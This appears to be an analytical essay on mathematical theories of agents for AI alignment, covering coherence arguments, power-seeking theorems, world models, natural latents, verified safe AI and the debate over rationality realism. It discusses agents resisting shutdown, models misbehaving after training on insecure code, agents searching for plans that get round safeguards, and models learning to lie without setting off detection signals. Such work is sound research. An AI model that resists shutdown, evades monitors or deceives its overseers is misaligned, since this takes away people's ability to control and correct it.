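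Betley and colleagues also describe the misaligned behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. It is hard to name an outcome that both insecure code and praise for Nazi ideology would bring about. Both are easier to explain as things a villain in a story might do. In this case, it is more accurate to describe the model as a character with typical traits than to assign it a utility function.

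## What have mathematical theories of agents proved, and on what assumptions?

Some theorists want to prove things about agents in general, including agents nobody has built yet, rather than measure the goals of particular language models. Alignment researchers have relied on four lines of this work, and each uses an assumption that works well in physics.

### Agents that avoid sure losses

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay a cent for each exchange it likes. If it starts with a plum, a trader can sell it a pear, then an apple, then a plum again, leaving it with the same fruit and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

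According to coherence arguments, an advanced AI system would notice such losses and change until nobody could exploit it with a series of offers. Its preferences would then satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so it would choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. If so, we know something about the mathematical form of an advanced agent's goals, no matter how its developers trained it.

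Under gravity alone, moving a weight around a closed path neither requires nor releases net energy, so physicists can assign each position a potential energy. Coherence arguments similarly use the absence of losses around a loop of trades to assign a number to each outcome.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assumed their axioms and did not derive them from the need to avoid losses.

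The least plausible of these axioms is completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers a perfect piano to a scratched one, but has no preference between either piano and a holiday. No utility function fits these preferences, because the holiday would need the same utility as each piano, and the two pianos would then have equal utility.

A trader could try to exploit this agent by offering to swap its perfect piano for the holiday, and then the holiday for the scratched piano. The agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then accept the holiday but refuse the scratched piano. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Johan Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for completeness, but that Petersen has since formalized a rule that protects agents with incomplete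 preferences. Under a rule like this, choices depend on past offers as well as present ones, so the analogy with potential energy fails.

In any single series of trades, the agent acts as if it had a complete ranking once it has made the trade. But that ranking depends on which offers came first, so we can't use it to predict the agent's first choice.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample that does not depend on completeness. In a game of this kind, someone secretly draws a whole number, and a player can name a number or refuse to play. The player loses if the numbers match and wins if they don't. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names might be the one drawn. But refusing never maximizes expected utility, because there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number is unlikely enough to be worth naming. This example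 needs infinitely many options. In finite problems, there is a theorem that any strategy that no other strategy or random mixture always beats maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that every result already has a utility, which coherence arguments are supposed to derive.

Even a successful coherence argument might reveal little about how an agent behaves. If utility can depend on an agent's whole history, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function. The conclusion that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behavior only if we limit what the utility function can depend on, and we can't determine the right limits from the fact that the agent avoids losses.

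It is also unclear whether training would push a system towards maximizing utility. Training penalizes only the losses that occur during training, not every loss that a clever trader could cause. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers systems trained to obey absolute constraints, which hold whatever the benefit of breaking them. It points out that coherence arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, and such systems would not be trained on that kind of reward. Coherence arguments are a good reason to expect capable agents to avoid obvious money pumps, but not to expect them to have a single fixed utility function.

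### A fork with three ends

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents would usually do if they did maximize something. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A very patient agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the rewards on the way to its final state do not matter.

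Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to an off switch, where it stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, from which it can go to a laboratory or a garden and stay there. We don't know its reward function, but suppose the rewards at the three ends are 5, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off switch | Laboratory | Garden | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
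| 5 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Right |

The robot goes right in four of the six cases, or two thirds. The same is true for any three different numbers, because each end is equally likely to get the highest number. With n ends on the right and one on the left, it goes right in n/(n + 1) of the cases.

The general theorem is weaker. Suppose the final states the agent can reach by one action include a copy of those it can reach by another. Turner and colleagues proved that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later strengthened this to fractions like those in the example. With three places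 to stay besides the dead end, at least three quarters of the reassigned reward functions make it best to avoid the dead end.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent can obtain across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck at the off switch can expect 1/2, while an agent at the junction can expect 2/3 because it can pick the better of two ends. Going right therefore seeks power in this sense, although nobody gave the robot a desire for power or an instinct to survive. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

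The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about the next state compares the off switch with the junction and goes right in only half the cases.

The theorem relies on a symmetry, since it treats every way of assigning the rewards to the states as equally relevant. Physicists make a similar assumption when they explain why a gas fills a box. They count every arrangement of the molecules as equally likely, and in nearly all arrangements the molecules are spread out. Two facts support the physicists' assumption, since the molecules' motion keeps changing the arrangement and experiments confirm the predictions, but no comparable process keeps reassigning an AI system's rewards to different states.

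Developers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot's designers give the off switch the highest reward 90 per cent of the time, and the rewards are in random order otherwise. The robot then goes right, away from the off switch, in only about 7 per cent of cases (0.1 × 2/3). Turner and colleagues answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers' mistakes, and counting reward functions can't establish it.

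A trained network also may not pursue its reward, since many different goals could have produced the same behaviour in training. Networks tend to respond similarly to similar situations, so they are unlikely to learn most of the arbitrary assignments that the theorem counts. Language models also learn from stories and other text, which favour some outcomes over others. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave like a villain, which no count of final states would have predicted.

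Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned agents, which need not be optimal, by counting how many settings of an agent's parameters lead to each outcome. The theorem answers the objection that only an agent with human-like instincts would resist shutdown, but it does not give the probability that a particular AI system will. To find that probability, we would also have to know how likely training is to produce each setting.

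### Recovering a world model from choices

Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent's environment was known and asked what its goals would make it do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the goals are known, and proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of them must have learned to predict the effects of its actions.

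Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability p. Given any goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent. Its preferences do not have to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

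We can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to achieve either of two goals and seeing which one it attempts. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability p, and can return to the button each time. One goal is for the door to open at most r times in ten presses, and the other is for it to open more than r times in ten presses. The two goals require different first moves, so the robot has to choose one at the start.

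Suppose p is 0.3. In ten presses, the door then opens at most twice with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore picks "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. Someone who sees this switch but doesn't know p can calculate that p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred presses, the switch comes at r = 30, and p must be between about 0.296 and 0.306.

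An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate p̂ is still limited:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and at most 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which need only do a tenth as well as a perfect agent, must have an accurate model if it performs at that level on long enough goals.

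An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem would suggest.

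The limit is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and there are 101 steps, the limit is about 0.005, which is five times p. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without having learned about a rare accident that matters greatly for safety.

The proof assumes conditions like those of an ideal physics laboratory: the rules never change, the current state contains all the relevant initial conditions, and the agent can return to the same state and repeat an action as often as it likes. Economies do not allow such repetition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions by extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

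Richens and colleagues give an agent goals and use its choices to recover a model of the environment. Alignment researchers usually have the opposite problem, because they can observe an AI system's choices but don't know its goals, and they need a model of the environment to infer them. Since the theorem relies on goals that the researchers choose, it doesn't show what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

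### Concepts that two agents must share

Even if an AI system has an accurate model of the world, its concepts may differ from ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to translate its concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. To explain how these are related, each agent uses a latent variable, which is something inferred rather than observed, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

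- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ does not help to predict X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, take two tickets from the same roll. Each has the roll's colour, red or blue, and its own random number. The colour is a natural latent because either ticket reveals it and the tickets have nothing else in common.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob can work it out from any latent of his own that satisfies mediation. If Bob's latent did not specify the colour of the tickets, seeing one red ticket would help him predict that the other is red, so his latent would not satisfy mediation. Bob's latent must therefore contain the colour, but it may also contain extra information, such as the number on the first ticket.

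Only natural latents are guaranteed to have a translation. Bob could use the whole of either ticket as his latent, since both choices satisfy mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she can work out her latent from either ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, the uncertainty that remains after translation is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

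In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's concept is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails, and Bob's is the exact bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. Unless the coin is almost fair, the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and ε₂ is about 0.058 bits. Bob can therefore work out Alice's concept with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

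The guarantee becomes much weaker when the two things are only loosely related. Suppose X₁ is the toss of a fair coin, and X₂ matches it 90 per cent of the time. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, mediation holds exactly, but someone who sees only X₂ has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. The limit is then 0.94 bits, almost as much as the one bit the latent contains. For many pairs of things, no useful natural latent exists.

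Wentworth and Lorell's model case is a gas at a steady temperature. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes the other details of distant portions nearly independent. This separation of scales lets engineers ignore the shapes of molecules. Whether concepts like "harm" or "consent" work the same way is an empirical question. Different situations would have to reveal the same concept and have no other relevant connection.

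The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A more capable AI system may predict better than people do, especially in the areas where people most want to understand it. Wentworth and Lorell add that when a natural latent exists, agents still have to find out which word refers to it.

### Building systems that fit the theory

Engineers could also try to design AI systems and their surroundings so that a theory applies, as economists did with auctions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does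 not.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

A proof that an agent is safe is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the proof covers 1,000 steps and the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each one, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To guarantee 99.9 per cent, the chance of error would have to be about one in a million per step.

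Accurate world models already exist for some aircraft controllers, whose designers know what conditions the controllers will face. The most ambitious models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider are ones a computer has verified against the laws of physics. But they acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Those facts are initial conditions that evolution produced, and researchers have to discover them by observation.

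Critics have made this their main objection. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules, and that even with such rules, a verifier could not get accurate enough initial conditions. A reply to that paper points out that physicists know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers need to verify only systems they have designed to be verifiable. This is a good answer for a computer chip, but not for a patient or an economy, which nobody designed that way. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

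Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, and they offer a partial solution. The world model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. This may work for a self-driving car, since there is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can run. For a system that advises millions of people or trades in financial markets, such a list could make nearly every action impossible to prove safe. A shorter list would require a reliable theory of how people behave.

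They also argue that any safety plan depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues partly supports this, but the model that a capable agent must have can leave out rare events, which a safety proof needs to cover.

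Dalrymple then directed a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aimed to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan included training specialised AI systems and demonstrating safety guarantees in physical settings such as energy grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so funding a separate team to develop these abilities no longer made sense. The programme later dropped the planned second phase of physical demonstrations and made cybersecurity its priority.

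*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, redirects £18 million from training AI models to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann, who wrote the plan and has replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified safeguards is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In 2026 it invited teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a demonstration.

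Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers write the rules that software follows. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. With AI agents, such proofs may now take much less work. But this progress is mostly in the verifier and in world models of software, not in models of people or living things.

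Ammann writes that the programme may have to shift its target "from correctness to consistency" in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics. A verifier could then confirm that a model's assumptions do not contradict each other, but not that they are true. The old equation relating unemployment to inflation would have passed that test, but it failed when governments relied on it.

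## Should alignment researchers expect a compact theory of agents?

If a verifier checks only whether assumptions are consistent, someone still has to supply true ones. For an AI system that acts in the world, these include assumptions about how people and other AI systems will behave. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a short mathematical theory of agents could supply them.

### Momentum or fitness?

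The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo framed the dispute by asking whether rationality is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for any moving object. Fitness matters just as much in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because it would have to cover the whole body, all the genes and the environment. A thick white coat, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic and would harm it in the Sahara. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, an outline of the debate, Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that rationality is like momentum.

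Ngo rejected that view at the time, because human brains, human concepts and neural networks are all messy. People can reason about things their ancestors never met, which suggests that intelligence is general, but that doesn't make it easy to formalize. Fitness isn't easy to formalize just because an animal can thrive in an unfamiliar habitat. We can predict a colleague's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and goals to them, but Ngo worried most about extrapolating this method to a far more intelligent agent. That might be like using Newton's mechanics in place of relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like reasoning about outer space with instincts that come from throwing stones.

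Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that a general theory can be much simpler than any of the cases it covers. A theory of planets is simpler than a description of the Earth, because the description must also include everything that distinguishes the Earth from other planets. Similarly, one line of code can print every whole number in turn, but specifying a random thousand-digit number takes about 3,300 bits. On this view, biology and economics are messy because they deal with particular things that happened to arise, which a theory of rational agents in general would not have to do.

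The line of code does not, however, help someone who wants one particular number. Kosoy accepts that each further detail about an agent, such as its hardware or surroundings, adds a messier layer to the theory. This already happens with speed. Theorists can say that a problem takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, without choosing a particular kind of computer, but whether it takes 245n³ steps depends on the machine.

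Kosoy wants the general layer anyway, because the knowledge engineers need depends on the danger. Aircraft designers need mechanics if a wing might break and electromagnetism if lightning might strike. Kosoy traces the danger from AI to Goodhart's law, which applies to anything that optimizes a measure. Suppose an AI system's score S is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among systems with score S, the average true quality is

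Sτ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the quality and σ² is the variance of the error. Lucas's baker used the same fraction to interpret a rise in the price of bread. If the two variances are equal, systems that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Developers who search until they find a score of 8 get an average quality of 4, so the gap between score and quality has doubled.

This formula holds whether developers are selecting networks or a company is selecting employees, which supports Kosoy's view. But it doesn't supply the variances, and it fails if extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve implies. In that case, selecting harder may eventually bring no improvement in quality at all. So someone has to measure the errors of each kind of system, which supports Ngo's.

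Kosoy also argues for using mathematics where exact numbers are unavailable. Informal arguments rely partly on intuitions that other people cannot inspect and that even the person arguing may not understand. Definitions and proofs make the steps explicit, so others can check them and build on them. Mathematics also corrects our intuitions about which explanations are simple, which once led people to attribute storms to angry gods. People can make a sandwich without a theory because their instincts suit the task and a bad sandwich does little harm. Theory matters more for dangerous AI systems because they are unfamiliar and people may not be able to tolerate many mistakes with them.

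One mathematician objected that research in pure mathematics also depends on intuition and context. Finding a proof does, but a finished proof is still much easier to check than an informal argument, and computers can now check proofs.

### A theory without exact predictions

Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that a theory of agents would probably be closer to fitness than to momentum, and wanted one anyway. Biologists cannot calculate a fox's fitness from its traits, but they would understand much less about foxes without the theory of natural selection. They can also build on the concept. According to the theory of kin selection, a gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread if

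rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so helping pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For first cousins r is 1/8, and the gain must be more than eight times the loss. The rule is very short, but biologists have to measure b and c separately for each species and situation.

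Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, was more optimistic and expected a theory of agents with limited computing power to be about as exact as electromagnetism, whose equations also need measured constants for each material. Demski doubted this because even the most general theories of rational prediction depend on an arbitrary choice. In Ray Solomonoff's theory, an ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and unlike a physicist's choice of units, the choice of language can change the predictions. If it takes 1,000 bits to translate from one language to another, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. With enough data, predictors that use different languages will eventually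 agree, but an agent may have to act long before then.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, doubted that an imprecise theory would help much. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer lets them forget the one below. A programmer adding two whole numbers in Python can ignore how the computer stores them. In C, a large sum may not fit in the available space, so the programmer has to remember that detail of the layer below. People could build search engines on top of logic gates because the layers in between are nearly exact.

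Shah argued that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions one layer above the theory itself. Doctors can use the theory of natural selection to predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But scientists who want to know how an antidepressant works should study animals that take it, rather than evolutionary fitness. *Something like realism about rationality* breaks Shah's argument into three premises: imprecise theories are very hard to use two or more layers up, advanced AI systems are at least two layers above a theory of rational agents, and such a theory will always be imprecise. Shah held these views with only weak confidence.

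Errors accumulate across layers. If five layers each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work together only 59 per cent of the time. But one reply to Shah was that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because the designers allowed for it. If each layer has three independent copies and uses the majority result, it fails only 2.8 per cent of the time, and all five layers work together 87 per cent of the time. Engineers can therefore build on inexact parts if they know how often the parts fail and if the failures are independent, but copies of one AI model would often make the same mistake.

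Shah did not expect a theory of rational agents to come with useful bounds on its errors. Demski answered that a good security argument needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely, not an accurate model of the attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions must be about the system people build, where it is hardest to be confident. Shah's argument is stronger as long as developers train networks whose goals they cannot read. Demski's works for a system that keeps a network behind simpler software, because the assumptions can be about that software.

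In a comment on Altair's 2025 essay, Ngo reported now holding a view very close to the one the 2018 essay criticized, and wanting to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Is agency like computation?

Altair's essay compares the study of agents to computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can and cannot compute. A computation is the same whether a chip or a clerk with a pencil carries it out. Once theorists had a good definition of computation, they could prove important theorems without checking them against the world. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

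Altair expects agency to be similar and sees no role for experiments in the present work, since in Altair's view powerful agents do not exist yet and current models do not display what the theory is about. Altair thinks that decades of life among other people already provide enough observations, and that the missing step is to find the right mathematical objects and prove theorems about them.

Critics replied that computation may be an exception. Few intuitive ideas have turned out to have a short, exact definition, so anyone who reasons from computation has picked one of the cases that worked. One critic added that experiments could test how far people and AI models behave like agents at all. Another reader compared the field to string theory, a proposed theory of particles whose distinctive effects are far beyond the reach of any experiment.

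Altair answered that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after a little over three years there is nothing to test yet. This is a reasonable reply for a young project, but it means the comparison with computability is so far a hope about how the project will turn out.

The history of computability suggests testing whether different definitions of an agent pick out the same systems. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published definitions of computation that looked completely different, and Turing proved that both picked out the same functions. Later definitions agreed too. This agreement was even better than that among Regnault's air thermometers, because it was proved mathematically. Theorists of agency have results about money pumps, power-seeking and world models, but each starts from a different idea of what an agent is, and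 nobody has proved that these ideas pick out the same systems.

Experiments can already provide evidence about such theories. A reader of Altair's essay had predicted that language models would do fairly well at the kind of prediction Solomonoff described, without extra training for it, and later reported that this was apparently right. The reader admitted that the connection is loose, but people could check this prediction from abstract theory on an existing model.

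### Six assumptions that physicists can often make

In *no one size fit all epistemic strategy*, Adam Shimi, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, credits the success of physics partly to how easy its problems were and not only to the genius of physicists. For example, physicists can use what the physicist Anthony Zee calls the dull function hypothesis, the guess that an unknown function will be a simple one. Suppose a falling stone has covered 1, 4 and 9 units of distance after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The function t² fits, but so does t² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). The first gives 16 units after 4 seconds and the second gives 22. Physicists guess t², and such guesses are usually right. Nobody could have guessed the function that a language model uses to predict the next word of a text, since that function has billions of parameters.

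Shimi lists other regularities that help physicists: the objects are interchangeable, experiments do not change the laws, and theories do not change what they describe. Where such regularities don't occur naturally, people can sometimes build them into a system. For example, designers of programming languages forbid some instructions so that software can check a program before it runs.

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Shimi set out six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing, and argued that all six fail by default in alignment. Each also fails in some other field, but Shimi considered alignment unusual because all six fail together.

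| Assumption | Another field where it fails | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: there is a known limit on the forces or attacks to expect | Distributed computing, where a message may take any length of time | Developers can test one model's limits, but the next model may exceed them |
| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Archaeology | Mostly true of present agents, but not of much more capable ones |
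| Iteration: people can try again after a failure | Preventing nuclear war | True as long as people notice failures and can repair the damage |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averages over present behaviour predict the future | Finance, where one crash can outweigh years of ordinary trading | False when an agent searches for unlikely plans |
| Closedness: researchers can study the system apart from its surroundings | Computer security, where a chip's power use can reveal a secret key | False for agents that use the internet and other programs |
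| Newtonian reactions: an intervention has a direct and predictable effect | Cancer treatment, where cells can switch to another growth signal | Often false, as when training on insecure code changed unrelated behaviour |

Direct access to agents has changed most since 2022. Researchers can now watch AI agents work on long tasks and study real misbehaviour, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Altair's claim that current models do not display the phenomenon is therefore hard to defend for agency in general, though it is easier to defend for systems that people could not stop. Researchers can learn about those systems from experiments on present agents only if the same theory covers both, which is disputed.

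Iteration also works better today than Shimi's argument might suggest. When engines shook violently and metal sheets warped in tests, the Apollo engineers Shimi admired kept testing and changing the designs until the parts stopped breaking. AI developers do much the same when they find a fault in a model and retrain it. But Shimi was concerned about a system powerful enough that its first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, so developers can't wait until it exists to learn about it by trial and error.

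The assumption about averages fails when an agent can search for exceptions. Suppose one plan in a million gets around a safeguard. A system that picks a single plan at random will almost never find one, but an agent that can check a million random plans before it acts has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Someone who had studied only the average plan would have considered the safeguard excellent. Bankers searched in the same way for bundles of bad loans that would get a high rating.

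### What each comparison predicts

If agents are like the systems physicists study, researchers should find equations that keep the same form across AI models and need only a few measured numbers for each. Different ways of measuring a goal should also agree more closely as the methods improve. It would count against this view if better methods kept giving conflicting results, or if each generation of models needed new variables instead of new values for the old ones. The evidence so far is unfavourable, since utilities that predicted models' choices did not predict their effort. But thermometers disagreed by several degrees in the 1770s, so early disagreement between measurements does not rule out a compact theory.

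If agents are more like the populations geneticists study, theorists should expect idealized models and results about limits. Demski's example is logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved yet. Its probabilities become consistent in the long run, but the procedure needs enormous computing power. Researchers could use such a theory to decide what to measure and to predict which direction a change should shift behaviour, but not exactly how a given model will act. Experiments could still show the theory to be wrong. For example, the theorem on power-seeking suggests that agents should avoid shutdown more often when it closes off more of their options. Researchers could train many agents on varied tasks, changing only how many options shutdown closes off. If the agents showed no such tendency, the idealized model would be wrong even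 about the direction of the effect.

If theories of AI agents turn out to be like macroeconomics, relations that hold in past data will break when developers rely on them. Suppose a signal inside a model reveals 95 per cent of its lies, and developers then train the next model not to set off the signal. On this view, the new model will learn to lie without setting it off, at least some of the time. It would count against this view if the signal still caught 95 per cent of lies after several rounds of such training. Checking this would require an independent method of finding the lies that the signal missed.

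Auctions suggest that theory will be reliable only where engineers write the rules. For example, an AI agent might be able to propose payments but not make them, while a small verified program refuses any payment above a limit. A proof about that program holds whatever the agent wants. If a theory accurately predicted the behaviour of agents from several companies, in settings that nobody had simplified, it would show that theory can also be reliable where engineers don't write the rules. Agents could undermine the use of verified programs by repeatedly getting around them in ways the proofs don't cover, such as persuading a person to make the payment.

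These predictions are compatible where they concern different things. The payment limit would still work if the agent's goals were as hard to measure as fitness, or if a signal that once revealed lies no longer did.

### When proofs become cheap

When the dispute began, only people could prove new theorems about agents, and the work was slow. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, so theorems about agents may soon be much easier to prove.

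This suggests that choosing the right definitions has become the step that most limits progress in alignment theory, although no study has tested this directly. Someone has to state a theorem exactly before an AI system can prove it, and theorists have not agreed on exact definitions of "agent" or "safe". A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything that matters. For example, if "agent" means anything that maximizes some utility function, even a system that does nothing is an agent.

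There are reasons to doubt this inference. A lack of good definitions may always have limited progress, since Altair's main difficulty in 2025 was finding the right mathematical objects. AI systems may also learn to propose good definitions themselves.

Faster proofs should also make good definitions easier to find. A theorist who proposes a definition of a safe agent can ask an AI system to derive consequences from the definition and to look for a useless or dangerous system that satisfies it. Mathematicians have always improved definitions this way, but each round used to take much longer. Faster rounds would eliminate bad definitions quickly but might still leave many consistent ones, each with its own theorems. Experiments would then matter more than Altair expects, because researchers would have to find out which definitions fit the agents that developers train.
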